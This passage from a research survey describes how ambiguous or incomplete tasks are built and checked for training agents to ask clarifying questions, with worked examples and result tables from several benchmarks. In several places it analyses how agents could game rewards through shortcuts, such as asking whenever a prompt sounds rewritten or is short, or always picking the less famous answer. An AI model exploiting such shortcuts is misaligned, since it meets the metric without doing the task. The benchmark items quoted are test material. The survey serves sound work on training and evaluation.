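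Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) controlled more closely which information was removed when they built a dataset for CLARITI, a model trained to ask questions about software issues. Two of them read experts' notes on 112 seriously underspecified issues and sorted the gaps into six categories: error information, expected behaviour, implementation details, external references, steps to reproduce the problem, and version or environment. GPT-5 then marked which categories each of the 500 SWE-Bench Verified issues contained, with quotations as evidence. Finally, they had GPT-5 write three variants of each issue, each omitting randomly chosen categories, for a total of 1,500.

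An off-the-shelf coding agent solved 23.7% of a sample of 700 variants, each with one to three categories hidden, compared with 43.8% when it had the full issues. Even if the user's answers restored all the hidden information, asking would raise the average training reward only from 0.237 to 0.438, so a total question penalty above about 0.2 would make guessing the better policy.

Their worked example shows that the categories are hard to separate. The issue concerns Astropy, an astronomy library, and proposes warning users before a change in how tables store certain arrays. GPT-5 listed the warning under both expected behaviour and implementation details. Only expected behaviour was supposed to be hidden, but removing the warning also removed part of the implementation details. GPT-5 could also see the code that eventually fixed the issue, and it listed a description of that code among the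 implementation details it marked as "present". Neither a person nor a simulated user who had only the issue would know those details.

The 1,500 variants were for evaluation. To train CLARITI, Vijayvargiya and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V3, remove information from issues in other software projects, identify what was missing and turn each gap into a question. They discarded questions that mentioned anything found only in the full issue, because an agent that saw only the shortened issue couldn't have known to ask them. This gave them 3,000 examples for fine-tuning and 1,000 issues for reinforcement learning.

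### Using the structure of the task

Some tasks have a structure that already determines which parts a builder can remove. A mathematics problem, for example, has premises and a goal. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) used this structure to build the CRITIC-math dataset in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*. They had the model DeepSeek R1 split each problem into its goal, its premises and any background, copying the text exactly. A program then removed either the goal or one randomly chosen premise, and R1 assembled the remaining parts into a new problem.

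In one of the original problems, a bicycle travels at 20 feet per minute and the task is to find its speed in inches per second, which is 4. Removing the premise leaves the statement that a bicycle is travelling and the question of how fast. Removing the goal leaves the speed but no question.

Removing a premise doesn't always make a problem unsolvable, since the solver may be able to infer the missing premise from the others. R1 therefore checked each new problem and had to give at least two different interpretations of any it classified as incomplete. The final training set has 3,197 problems with a missing premise, 2,153 with a missing goal and 5,487 complete ones.

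Questions about databases have a structure too, because each one corresponds to a query in SQL, the standard database language. The SELECT part of a query names the column to return, FROM names the table, and WHERE sets the conditions. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ODUTQA-MDC*, made each part unclear in a different way, using questions about property sales, land auctions and company finances:

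- Column: they replaced its name with a vague phrase, so that a question about the "green coverage ratio" became "how is the environment?"
- Table: they left out the city or district, misspelled it, or paired a district with the wrong city.
- Condition: they shortened a long name, such as that of a housing project, to an abbreviation written by a language model.

The SQL query represents what the user wants, so it stays the same throughout. A program stores the original wording for the simulated user. Wang and colleagues expanded 76 question templates into 222 and filled them with database entries. After filtering and sampling, they had 25,105 questions, of which 5,095 were complete.

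Many of these gaps probably don't require asking the user. An agent that can search the database may be able to match an abbreviated project name to the full one or correct a misspelled city. If the user's question names a project but leaves out the city, the agent could identify the city by searching for the project in every city's table. A vague reference to the "environment" is different because the database can show which columns exist but not which one the user meant.

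Pranav and colleagues started with long, detailed descriptions of images. A language model split each description into separate details and gave each detail an importance weight between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no check, such as "Is the car red?" They then hid a random number of details, from 1 to a fixed maximum, picking them one at a time with probability proportional to weight. A second model turned the remaining details into a short, natural request.

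Suppose a description has three details: a red car with weight 0.9, a cat with weight 0.6 and a cloudy sky with weight 0.3. The weights add up to 1.8, so the program removes the car first with probability 0.9/1.8 = 50%, the cat with 33% and the sky with 17%. If it hides two of the three, the car is missing from 85% of requests, the cat from 73% and the sky from 42%. The agent therefore gets the most practice at asking about important details, but it can't assume that the same ones are always missing.

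### What people check

Models and programs do most of the work in all six constructions, and people check much less of it:

| Construction | Automated | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|
| LHAW | Segments, scores, rewriting and agent trials | The four categories |
| Ambig-SWE | Summaries and lists of missing facts | A qualitative review of the summaries |
| CLARITI's evaluation set | Category labels and rewriting | The six categories, and a check of 50 rewrites |
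| CRITIC-math | Splitting, reassembly and a first check | A check of 128 problems |
| ODUTQA-MDC | Filling templates, abbreviating and paraphrasing | Template design, and a check of two questions per template |
| Redacted image descriptions | Splitting, weighting and rewriting | No human data needed beyond the original descriptions |

For CLARITI, the reviewers checked whether each rewrite in a sample of 50 left out the intended categories, kept the others and still looked like a plausible GitHub issue. Even if all 50 were correct, up to about 6% of the full set, or 90 of the 1,500 variants, could be faulty at the usual 95% confidence level.

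For CRITIC-math, three PhD students reviewed 128 problems that R1 had judged incomplete and disagreed with it on five. At that rate, about 210 of the 5,350 incomplete training problems would be mislabelled. The true number may be higher, because the students saw R1's reasoning before giving their own verdicts and so were more likely to agree with it.

Wang and colleagues' checks cover more questions for the same effort, because each template they checked produced more than 100 questions on average. They revised each template until its two sample questions were fluent, correctly labelled and still missing the intended information. Correcting a template fixes every question made from it, but a mistake that the two samples don't reveal will also appear in all of those questions.

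### Traces in the wording

A model that rewrites a prompt often changes more than the builder intended. The incomplete tasks then differ from the complete ones in style as well as content, and an agent could learn to ask whenever it sees that style, without noticing what is missing.

Even LHAW's small edits have this problem. The rewriting model had instructions to preserve the original formatting and remove only the chosen segments, but in the spreadsheet task, all three versions also correct the grammar elsewhere, changing "make formatting" to "make formatting edits" and "all changes" to "all your changes". These corrections are unrelated to the colour or the alignment, but they distinguish every rewritten prompt from the original.

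Longer rewrites leave more obvious traces. In the Astropy example, GPT-5 replaced the library's term, `Table`, with "the tabular container", which a developer would be unlikely to write. It also added a list headed "Questions", although the instructions had ruled out extra formatting. One of the CRITIC-math originals is a casual, lower-case problem about how many people at "my school" take each subject, but R1's version is more formal, with students "enrolled" in three subjects "simultaneously". Since the complete problems in the dataset keep their original wording, formal language could become a sign that something is missing.

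Some traces come from the removal itself. Another CRITIC-math problem gives a robot's speed and the time it takes to travel down a hallway, and the solver must find the hallway's length. After the program dropped the premise with the time, the question in R1's reassembled problem still referred to "the hallway", though nothing before it had mentioned one. This clue is more useful because people also refer to things they have forgotten to explain.

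Repeated templates make the cues easier to learn. Only 38 of Wang and colleagues' 222 templates have an unclear column, and the vague phrases in them recur across many questions. They trained BERT, a small language model, to recognise these questions, and it reached 99.8% accuracy. The vague phrase is a legitimate reason to ask, but a model could score this well by memorising a short list of phrases. It might then miss an unclear column that a user described in other words.

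Builders could reduce the difference in style by having the same model paraphrase the complete version of each task. Both versions would then be worded in that model's style, so the missing information would be the main difference between them. Builders would also need to check the paraphrases, in case the model accidentally dropped a detail.

### How many details to remove

Removing more details makes a task harder to complete by guessing, because the agent has to get all of them right. If it guesses each missing detail correctly 30% of the time, it succeeds on 30% of tasks with one detail missing, but on only 0.3² = 9% of tasks with two. An agent that asks also succeeds less often: if it notices and resolves each gap 70% of the time, its success rate falls from 70% to 49%. Asking then succeeds more than five times as often as guessing, up from just over twice as often, so the training signal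 in favour of questions is clearer. But successful attempts of both kinds are rarer, and a weak agent may not have any to learn from.

Pu and colleagues compared off-the-shelf models' performance with one and two segments missing on 100 tool-use tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that each model passed at least once in three attempts.

| Model | One missing, no user | One missing, with user | Two missing, no user | Two missing, with user |
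|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.0% | 71.1% | 43.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.7% | 76.3% | 35.5% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6% | 63.2% | 38.7% | 66.1% |

Without a user, the average pass rate was 50.5% with one segment missing and 39.3% with two. With a user, it was about the same in both cases, at 70.5% and 72.9%. Having a user therefore raised the pass rate by 20 points when one segment was missing and by almost 34 when two were. By the simple calculation above, the pass rate should fall when a second segment is removed, even with a user. It may not have fallen because agents can ask about several details in a single question.

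The comparison is rough, however. Each of the 100 prompts came from a different task. The totals imply that 38 had one segment missing and 62 had two, and the second group may have contained harder tasks. Pu and colleagues also selected the prompts to get a certain mix of outcome-critical, divergent and benign gaps. A better test would remove one segment and then a second from the same tasks.

Wang and colleagues' results are closer to the simple calculation. With the off-the-shelf model Doubao Seed 1.6, their system correctly judged whether the table was unclear in 81.4% of cases and whether a condition was unclear in 73.7%. Multiplying these gives 60%, and the system got every part of a question right 61.2% of the time. The other four models they tested were also within two percentage points of the product. Finding one gap seems to make finding another neither much easier nor much harder.

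Pranav and colleagues vary the number of gaps in each training task because an agent trained on a fixed number could learn to ask that many questions and stop. The number is never zero, so every request in their training set has something missing. In CLARITI's dataset, the number of gaps measures difficulty less exactly, because a single hidden category can contain several facts, such as an error message and the line of code that caused it.

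### When the shorter prompt is a different task

Removing an email's recipient or a premise of a math problem leaves an obvious gap, because the agent can't send the email or calculate a length from a speed alone. But a task that loses a restriction, such as the age range in a search for users, can still be complete, though different from the original.

Pu and colleagues look for such cases among variants on which every attempt failed in the same way. They then use a language model to judge whether all the attempts reached the same answer and whether that answer satisfies the shortened prompt. If both are true, they classify the variant as a new task and discard it. They discarded 18 of the 233 office variants made by deletion.

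This filter can miss requests that leave the choice to the agent. For example, the agent might choose a different colour in each of three attempts at the spreadsheet task after reading "an appropriate color". Each attempt satisfies the prompt but fails the check for sky blue. Because the results differ, the judge wouldn't classify the variant as a new task, and it would stay in the dataset as one where the agent should have asked. A stricter filter would judge each attempt separately and discard the variant if several different results satisfy the shortened prompt.

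The same thing can happen when a model rewrites the whole text. The original Astropy issue proposes a specific change to the code. GPT-5's version suggests re-evaluating whether the current behaviour is still needed and collecting examples for and against it. An agent could reasonably respond with an analysis and no code, and would then fail every test.

Nearly all of the redacted image requests would be new tasks by the stricter standard, because an image generator can always produce something that fits a shorter description. Asking the user is still worthwhile if users usually want more than they write down. That is plausible for images but much less so for database searches, since someone who asks for all users probably wants all of them. Before removing a restriction, a builder therefore has to consider whether a real user would probably leave it out and still expect the agent to follow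 it.

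## How are ambiguous tasks and tasks that depend on the user's knowledge built?

Cutting words from a prompt can't make it contradictory, and the remaining text often reveals the missing detail. Builders who want more control first decide what only the user will know. They then write the request, and sometimes the files the agent works with, so that the task depends on that information.

### A target and its better-known double

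Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *InteractComp*, built 210 search questions that each fit at least two things: a little-known target and a more popular look-alike, the distractor. Their annotators, master's and PhD students, followed four steps:

1. Choose a target and a more popular distractor that resembles it.
2. Sort the target's attributes into those it shares with the distractor and those it doesn't.
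3. Write the question using only shared attributes.
4. Give the distinguishing attributes to the simulated user.

Each question uses only attributes that the target and the distractor share. On its own, the question must fit more than one candidate, but with the user's facts added, it must fit only the target. At least two annotators also reworded each question and checked that the same candidates still fit, to make sure the ambiguity comes from the missing facts and not from the phrasing.

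Suppose the target is Uruguay and the distractor is Argentina. Both are South American countries with a capital on the Río de la Plata, a sun on the flag and a men's football World Cup title. A question that asks for a country with these features has two answers that look correct, and searching only confirms that both fit. The user knows that the country hosted the first World Cup and has fewer than four million people. If the agent asks whether the population is above ten million, the user says no, which leaves only Uruguay.

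One of the real questions describes a team sport in which players take turns hitting a projectile at over 100 miles per hour. The answer is Hornussen, a Swiss game, though most people would say baseball. The user knows that players whip a plastic puck with a long rod and that defenders block it with wooden boards. In one failed attempt, an agent asked four questions, searched three times and answered "Ice Hockey". It explored only features typical of hockey, such as the puck, and asked nothing that could distinguish Hornussen from its first guess.

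The popular distractor makes guessing much less accurate than choosing at random between two candidates. Eight off-the-shelf models, none newer than 2025, answered 1.4–7.6% of the questions correctly without searching or asking. With the user's facts in the prompt, they answered 41–72% correctly.

In training, however, the pairing would create a shortcut, because the correct answer is always the less famous candidate. An agent that learned this rule would pick Uruguay every time without asking. A builder could prevent this by making the famous candidate the target in half the tasks. With two candidates, no fixed rule would then succeed more than half the time, and asking could raise the success rate by up to 50 percentage points. Deng and colleagues recommend their questions for reinforcement learning but tested only off-the-shelf models, so their results can't show whether agents would learn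 the shortcut.

### Blockers written by hand

In HiL-Bench, by Trinh and colleagues, trained annotators added three to five blockers, of the three kinds described earlier, to each software or database task. They edited the request, the code, the database and the documents that explain the database. One question is about "overcrowded" schools, but nothing in the database defines overcrowding. Another is about the "early days of the platform", which could mean almost any period. A third is about patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric.

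Every blocker has to meet seven criteria, and reviewers reject it if it fails any of them. Two of these, mentioned earlier, are that the agent can neither guess the answer nor look it up. The other five are:

- Realism: it could come up in real work.
- Criticality: the result would be wrong or unusable without the answer.
- Objectivity: it has one exact resolution, such as a particular separator and not "an appropriate separator".
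- Independence: resolving one blocker doesn't reveal the answer to another.
- Non-contrived: it grows out of the existing task, not out of a requirement that no engineer would think of.

Each task went through five or six rounds of human review. The annotators couldn't use placeholders such as "TODO", because these would show the agent where to ask. For software tasks, the builders collapsed the project's version history so that an agent couldn't find the original text there. For database tasks, they required the correct query to return at least one row, because otherwise any wrong query that returned nothing would have passed.

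Requiring blockers to be objective and independent makes the tasks easy to score but excludes many gaps found in real requests. A client who wants a web page to "feel friendlier" has no exact value in mind, and the answer to one question often settles another. An agent trained only on objective, independent blockers could learn to expect a precise answer to every question.

### Gaps that appear during the work

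The annotators placed the blockers so that an agent would discover many of them only as it worked. Trinh and colleagues tested this in the comparison mentioned earlier. Off-the-shelf Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the database blockers when it had tools to inspect the databases and 11% when it didn't. Recall fell mostly for missing and ambiguous information. It fell least for contradictions, which are often visible in the request itself but make up only 13% of the database blockers.

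An agent can't easily get around this by asking about everything at the start. One request includes the phrase "dominance rating", which sounds like a column name, and only an agent that opens the table learns that several columns could fit. An agent that hasn't looked would have to ask about every phrase that might be unclear, though it could have found most of the answers in the database. Suppose a request has twenty such phrases, four of them are blockers, and each question reduces the reward by 0.05. Asking about all twenty cancels the entire reward of 1 for success, while asking about the four reduces it by 0.2.

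The experiment covers one model and one kind of task. It shows that the agent has to inspect the database before it asks, but not that it has to spread its questions out. An agent could inspect the whole database, ask everything at once and then write the query. The main benefit for training may be that the right moment to ask varies. If every gap is visible in the prompt, an agent can learn to open with a question and never ask again.

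### Users who hold a finished product

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the simulated user a reference solution. Its set of tasks, ColBench, has two parts. In the programming part, the agent sees a function's name, inputs and a short description, while the user sees the finished code, up to 50 lines long. The agent has up to ten rounds to ask about conditions and unusual cases. It earns 1 if its function passes all ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise.

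A language model generated the functions, descriptions and tests from excerpts of web text, and a program discarded any function that failed its tests. This produced 10,000 training tasks and 1,000 test tasks. Zhou and colleagues inspected the test tasks by hand.

In the web design part, the user holds a finished page. The agent writes a draft, and the user compares it with the reference and describes the differences. An image model turns each page into a list of numbers, and the reward is the cosine similarity of the two lists, u and v:

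similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The table compares off-the-shelf models that had to answer immediately with the same models in conversation with the user. The similarity scores are multiplied by 100.

| Model | Functions solved: alone | Functions solved: with user | Page similarity: alone | Page similarity: with user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.9% | 22.4% | 63.1 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.8% | 35.0% | 61.8 | 73.7 |
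| o1-mini | 13.1% | 30.3% | 70.2 | 77.5 |
| GPT-4o | 16.2% | 40.4% | 68.6 | 78.1 |

Talking to the user more than doubled the success rate on programming tasks. After training with Zhou and colleagues' method, Llama 3.1 8B solved 40.4% of them, the same share as GPT-4o. On web design tasks, talking to the user raised similarity by only 7 to 12 points, because even a guessed page scored above 60. That adds only about 0.1 to the reward, so a total question penalty of 0.1 would cancel the benefit. The agent can also submit a draft and wait for corrections without noticing that anything is missing. It therefore mostly learns to revise from the web design tasks and has a stronger reason to ask in the programming tasks.

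ColBench's simulated user has the reference code, whereas a real user wouldn't need to request code they already had. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that real collaborators may have only a general idea of what they want. The simulated user can therefore answer questions that a real user may never have considered, such as what the function should return for an empty list. Sometimes the best response to such a question is "you decide", which an agent trained on ColBench would rarely get.

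### Users who hold preferences

Preferences are a more natural thing for a user to know. *AcCoRD* (2026) separates a user's goal, such as booking a trip, from the preferences that make one result better than another. In *SimRec* (2026), a shopping agent can use a tool to read a summary of the customer's long-term tastes, but it has to ask about the current need, which only the simulated customer knows. For example, a purchase history may reveal someone's shoe size, but not that today's shoes are a gift. The program checks a recommendation against a hidden set of suitable products.

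Open-ended requests are harder to score than functions that can be tested. In one environment in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), a user with a hidden persona asks for a good dinner recipe. The agent has three turns to find out what the user likes, and a language model then grades its answer from 1 to 10 using reference answers. Many recipes could suit the same person, so the grade depends on the grading model's judgment.

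Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, assembled eight environments in which the user has different kinds of knowledge:

| Environment | What the simulated user has | Training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TravelGym | Travel preferences | 925 |
| TauGym | Details of a service request | 500 |
| FunctionGym | A hidden rule for a set of numbers | 460 |
| TurtleGym | The twist in a mystery story | 423 |
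| IntentGym | The real intent behind a request | 380 |
| PersuadeGym | An opinion the agent must change | 378 |
| TelepathyGym | Something the agent must guess | 360 |
| SearchGym | A general question, with nothing hidden | 0 (test only) |

A language model writes the user's replies, while fixed rules determine whether the agent has made progress. The travel, service and intent environments contain a little over half of the training tasks and are closest to what assistants do. In the guessing games, the agent knows from the start that the user is hiding something, so these games can teach it to choose good questions but not to notice when it needs to ask one.

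All these environments assume the user already has a preference. Someone buying a first camera may not have one, and *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help users construct preferences in addition to eliciting them. If a conversation can change what the user wants, the intent θ is not a fixed hidden value, and an answer stored in advance may not match what the user wants by the end.

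### Vague requests and particular users in UserVille

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces UserVille, in which the agent gets a vague request and the user has the precise version, along with a preference about how the agent should ask. To make the requests vague, a language model rewrites each prompt to keep at most one key detail. This shortens software issues from 194 words to 11 on average, and research questions from 97 to 18. For example, one research question becomes "Which company employed an author who had worked in Nepal?"

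Each user has one of 20 preferences, such as accepting only multiple-choice questions or wanting no questions at all. Sun and colleagues kept eight preferences out of training, including questions in Italian and questions that contain a joke. They describe the preference as stated, so apparently the agent doesn't have to discover it and only the precise request is withheld.

They trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, for 200 steps with GRPO, using eight rollouts per prompt. Their method, PPP, adds three rewards, for productivity, proactivity and personalization:

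R = R_task + R_questions + R_preference

The first measures the result. The second depends on how much work the questions give the user. It adds 0.05 if the user could answer all of them from the precise request. It subtracts 0.1 for each question the user can't answer and 0.5 for each that would require extra work, such as reading code. The third adds 0.05 if the agent respects the user's preference and otherwise subtracts a penalty, as high as 1 for asking questions of a user who wanted none.

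A rollout with a perfect result earns 1 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 1.10 if it asks one easy question, and 1 − 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 if the question requires extra work. But Sun and colleagues cap a rollout's reward at 1 when they compare it with the group, so the bonuses have no effect in the first case. Differences in reward between rollouts with perfect results therefore come mostly from the penalties.

In the main software task, the agent had to find the functions that needed changing. The table gives results on vague requests. F1 is high only if the agent finds most of the right functions and lists few wrong ones. A session is "easy" if the user could answer all of the agent's questions from the precise request, but a session where the agent asks nothing and answers wrongly doesn't count as easy.

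| Model | F1 | Easy sessions | Preference followed when asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, off the shelf | 55.8 | 36.6% | 13.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B, off the shelf | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Seed-OSS-36B, trained on the task reward alone | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B, trained with PPP | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |

The task reward alone raised F1 as much as PPP did. The other two rewards made the agent's questions easier to answer and better suited to the user, but not more useful for this task. On the research questions, accuracy rose from 18.2% to 26.6% with PPP and to 25.5% with the task reward alone. PPP also raised the agent's success rate at repairing software from vague requests from 29% to about 36%, but on the original, precise issues the rate fell slightly, from 55.8% to about 53%.

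PPP raised the agent's ask rate on vague software requests from 50% to 100%, while the agent still seldom asked about precise ones. The agent may recognise missing information, but it could also be telling the requests apart by length, since the vague version has 11 words and the precise one has 194.

### Which cup does the user want?

*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help with Reinforcement Learning* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents Ask-to-Act, in which the instruction doesn't specify which object the user means. For example, a user tells a simulated household robot, "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table." The robot explores and finds two red cups, one white cup and two green cups, so a random choice is right 20% of the time. If the robot asks whether the cup is green and the user says yes, two candidates remain, and a question about the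 cup's location can identify the right one.

The objects differ in appearance, location or size, or in combinations of these, which gives five types of ambiguity. The robot may ask only yes-or-no questions about these three properties. It can ask about location to identify the right object, but it has to find the candidates itself. The robot must also find objects itself in the household tasks built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, where the simulated user answers questions about preferences but tells the robot to search when it asks where something is.

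Ramrakhya and colleagues trained a small vision-language model (half a billion parameters) for 50 million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains the model to predict future rewards and strengthens actions that turn out better than predicted. Before training, another language model with full knowledge of each scene listed the useful questions and the intermediate steps. The robot earned 10 points for completing the task, 2.5 for each intermediate step and up to 1 in total for useful questions. It lost 0.05 points for each question beyond the minimum needed and 0.01 for every step it took.

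The robot was tested in new homes, first on familiar types of task and then on harder ones that required more questions than any training task had.

| Agent | Success in new homes | Success on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of object, with a perfect planner | 37.3% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4o with camera images, off the shelf | 25.2% | 19.8% |
| Small model, fine-tuned on about 40,000 examples | 48.2% | 34.1% |
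| Small model, reinforcement learning without questions | 33.7% | 22.4% |
| Small model, reinforcement learning with questions | 89.8% | 65.2% |

The two reinforcement-learning agents had the same design, but only one could ask questions. The other did no better than choosing at random, so the gains of 56 and 43 points are good evidence that the agent that could ask used the answers. However, it asked about 2.6 times as many questions as necessary in the new homes. The penalty was probably too small to prevent this, since ten extra questions reduced the reward by 0.5 and success added 10.

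When rewarded only for success, the robot never completed a task. It had to explore, ask, pick up the right object and deliver it before earning any reward, so it probably succeeded too rarely to learn. Rewarding the physical steps but not the questions gave 34.9% in new homes, again close to chance.

### Cost, realism and guessing

The methods for building these tasks differ in how much human work they need, how closely the tasks resemble real requests, how reliably a program can check the result, and how well an agent can do without asking the user.

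| Construction | Work and number of tasks | Least realistic feature | Check on the result | Score without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InteractComp | Students wrote 210 questions | The user mentions only what also fits the famous answer | Short answer | 7–10% correct, with search |
| HiL-Bench | Annotators wrote blockers for 300 tasks, with 5–6 reviews | Every gap has one exact answer | Software tests or a query result | At most 5%, a condition of selection |
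| ColBench, functions | A model generated 11,000 | The user has the finished code | Ten tests | 7–16% solved |
| ColBench, web pages | Builders reused 10,500 existing pages | The user has the finished page | Image similarity | 62–70 out of 100 |
| UserVille, software | A model shortened existing issues | The user knows a long specification but writes 11 words | List of functions | F1 of 44, against 64.5 with the full issue |
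| Ask-to-Act | Builders generated tasks in a simulator | The robot can ask only three kinds of question | Right object in the right place | 37% by random choice |

The scores in the last column use different measures, so they give only a rough comparison. The generated ColBench functions are nearly as hard to guess as the handwritten search questions, so making tasks hard to guess doesn't always require expensive human work. The functions are also the best value for training because there are many of them and tests check them exactly. Their weakness is quality control, because a program can confirm that a function passes its tests but not that its description leaves out something a sensible user would have to supply.

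Handwritten blockers are the most realistic of these gaps, but 300 tasks are few for reinforcement learning, and an agent that sees the same ones repeatedly may memorise what to ask. It would be sensible to train mostly on generated tasks and keep the handwritten ones to test whether the agent still asks good questions when the tasks don't come from the generator it trained on.

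## How can a builder check that asking is necessary?

A builder can check a task by running agents on it in two ways. In the necessity test, the agents have nobody to ask, and they should fail. In the sufficiency test, they get all the withheld information at the start, and they should succeed.

For HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues accepted a task only if reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without the question tool and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time when given every answer. With fewer than 20 attempts per task, the 5% limit allows no passes.

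Neither test is enough alone. A task with a broken grader passes the necessity test because every agent fails the task, and a task with nothing missing passes the sufficiency test. Asking can raise the success rate by at most the difference between the two tests' success rates, which is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 at HiL-Bench's limits.

The office tasks in LHAW show why a builder needs to check that the full prompt is enough for a model to succeed. Pu and colleagues included at least 4 tasks, out of 13, that none of their reference models had fully completed, even with the full prompt. Models will probably fail every shortened version of such a task, whatever the builder removes, so the missing detail looks essential even if it isn't. On the 40 office variants that seemed to require a question, letting the models ask a user raised their pass rates from 2–15% to only 15–20%. Weak questions probably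 explain part of this, but the difficulty of the tasks may too, since the same models passed only 45–63% of the original versions.

A third run, in which the agent can ask, shows whether it gets the information it needs. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) compared five off-the-shelf models on a full task, on a partial or conflicting description with a chance to ask, and on the same description without that chance. In 62 paired episodes in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on the full task but failed on the partial or conflicting description even though it could ask. It asked no questions in 59 of those episodes.

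The necessity test can also make agents seem to need the user more than they do. Without a question tool, Claude Opus 4.6 often explored a HiL-Bench database at length but never made the critical tool call, such as running its query. This accounted for 33 of its 40 tool-use failures. An agent that submits nothing fails even when the missing value is easy to guess, so a builder should tell agents in this test to submit their best guess.

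Passing both tests shows that the agent needs something from the user, but not that it needs every withheld fact. In a task with four blockers, a single one that nobody can guess will make every agent fail, even if the other three are trivial. A builder can find the trivial ones by withholding one answer at a time and supplying the rest. *Asking What Matters* (2026), the paper behind CLARITI, uses a more thorough version on its 700 software variants, computing Shapley values, which average how much each category of information adds to success across combinations of the other categories.

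### Classifying variants by repeated attempts

To assign LHAW's classes, Pu and colleagues record the number of successful attempts without a user, c, and the end state of each attempt, which is the list of the grader's checks it passed and failed. The formal definitions are:

- Outcome-critical: c = 0.
- Divergent: c > 0, with more than one end state.
- Benign: c > 0, with a single end state, so every attempt succeeds.
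- New task: c = 0, with a single end state.

Suppose the complete prompt is "Put the overdue invoices in a file and send it to Dana. An invoice is overdue after 45 days." The grader checks that the file exists, that it lists the right invoices and that Dana received it. The builder deletes the 45-day rule and runs the agent three times. In the table, 1 means a check passed and 0 means it failed.

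| What the agent does | End states | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the rule in a policy document each time | (1,1,1), (1,1,1), (1,1,1) | Benign |
| Guesses 45 days once and 30 days twice | (1,1,1), (1,0,1), (1,0,1) | Divergent |
| Guesses 30 days each time | (1,0,1), (1,0,1), (1,0,1) | Outcome-critical or new task |

The last row fits the definitions of both "outcome-critical" and "new task", because every new task also has c = 0. The language-model judge that looks for new tasks decides between them by checking whether all the attempts reached one answer that satisfies the shortened prompt. The judge must answer no if the agent assumed anything the prompt doesn't state. The 30-day limit is such an assumption, so the variant is outcome-critical and the builder keeps it.

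Suppose the builder had instead kept the 45-day rule and deleted an instruction to include only invoices above $1,000. The agent lists all the overdue invoices in every attempt, and the end states are again (1,0,1) three times. The agent assumed nothing, so the variant is a new task and the builder discards it. Only comparing the attempts with the prompt can distinguish this case from the earlier one. The judge's instructions include the agent's responses but not the files the agent made, so the judge could miss the 30-day assumption if the agent didn't mention it.

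Deletion produced 233 office variants: 146 outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. The outcome-critical variants, about 63% of the total, appeared to require a question. At three attempts per variant, testing all 233 takes 699 attempts, or nearly five for each outcome-critical variant.

### How many attempts are enough?

Three failures are weak evidence that an agent can't succeed without asking. Even if it succeeds 30% of the time, it will fail three times in a row with probability 0.7³, or about 34%. The table shows the probability of no successes for other success rates and numbers of attempts.

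| True success rate without asking | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 12% |
| 30% | 34% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |

These errors accumulate in the finished set. If half the candidates had a true success rate of 30% and the other half 0%, about a quarter of those that failed three times would be guessable. To rule out a success rate of p or more at the usual 95% confidence level, a builder needs n attempts without a success, where

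(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This takes 9 attempts for a rate of 30%, 29 for 10% and 59 for 5%. Running 59 attempts on all 233 candidates would take 13,747 attempts. A builder can use far fewer by running three on each candidate, dropping every candidate with a success, and running more only on the rest.

Testing one model more times doesn't show how another would perform. In LHAW's software set, GPT-5.2 without a user passed none of the 31 outcome-critical variants and all of the divergent and benign ones, which suggests that the variants were classified by GPT-5.2's own attempts. Without a user, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 45% of the same 31 variants at least once in three attempts, Gemini 3 Flash 39% and Gemini 3 Pro 26%. Adding a user raised GPT-5.2's pass rate to 71% but Claude Sonnet 4.5's only to 48%, so asking was essential for GPT-5.2 but barely helped Claude Sonnet 4.5. Trinh and colleagues' rule,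 which requires several models to fail, is safer, but a builder training one agent mainly has to test that agent.

A few misclassified tasks do less harm in training than in a benchmark. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time by guessing and 90% of the time after asking, asking is better unless the penalty for questions exceeds 0.6. Divergent variants can therefore be useful training tasks. The builder needs a reliable estimate of the gap between the two success rates more than a class label, so that tasks with a small gap can be removed.

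### Problems that can't be solved without another fact

Formal problems allow a stronger check, because a program can prove that the available facts don't determine the answer. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, treat a problem as a set of variables linked by constraints. In one example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now:

y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1

The answer y can't be computed until x₀ is known, and then it follows immediately. Li and colleagues call such a problem 1-sufficient, meaning that the given facts don't determine the answer but would with the value of one more variable. These two conditions are the necessity and sufficiency tests in logical form, and a builder can check them without trial runs.

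For logic puzzles about a person called Alice, a program works backwards from the conclusion. It lists the sets of facts that would make the conclusion true and the sets that would make it false, then looks for a set from each list that differ in a single fact. Suppose Alice is stubborn if she is jittery and strange, and not stubborn if she is jittery but not strange. The program removes "strange" and keeps "jittery". It then checks that "jittery" alone doesn't determine whether she is stubborn, and discards the puzzle if it does.

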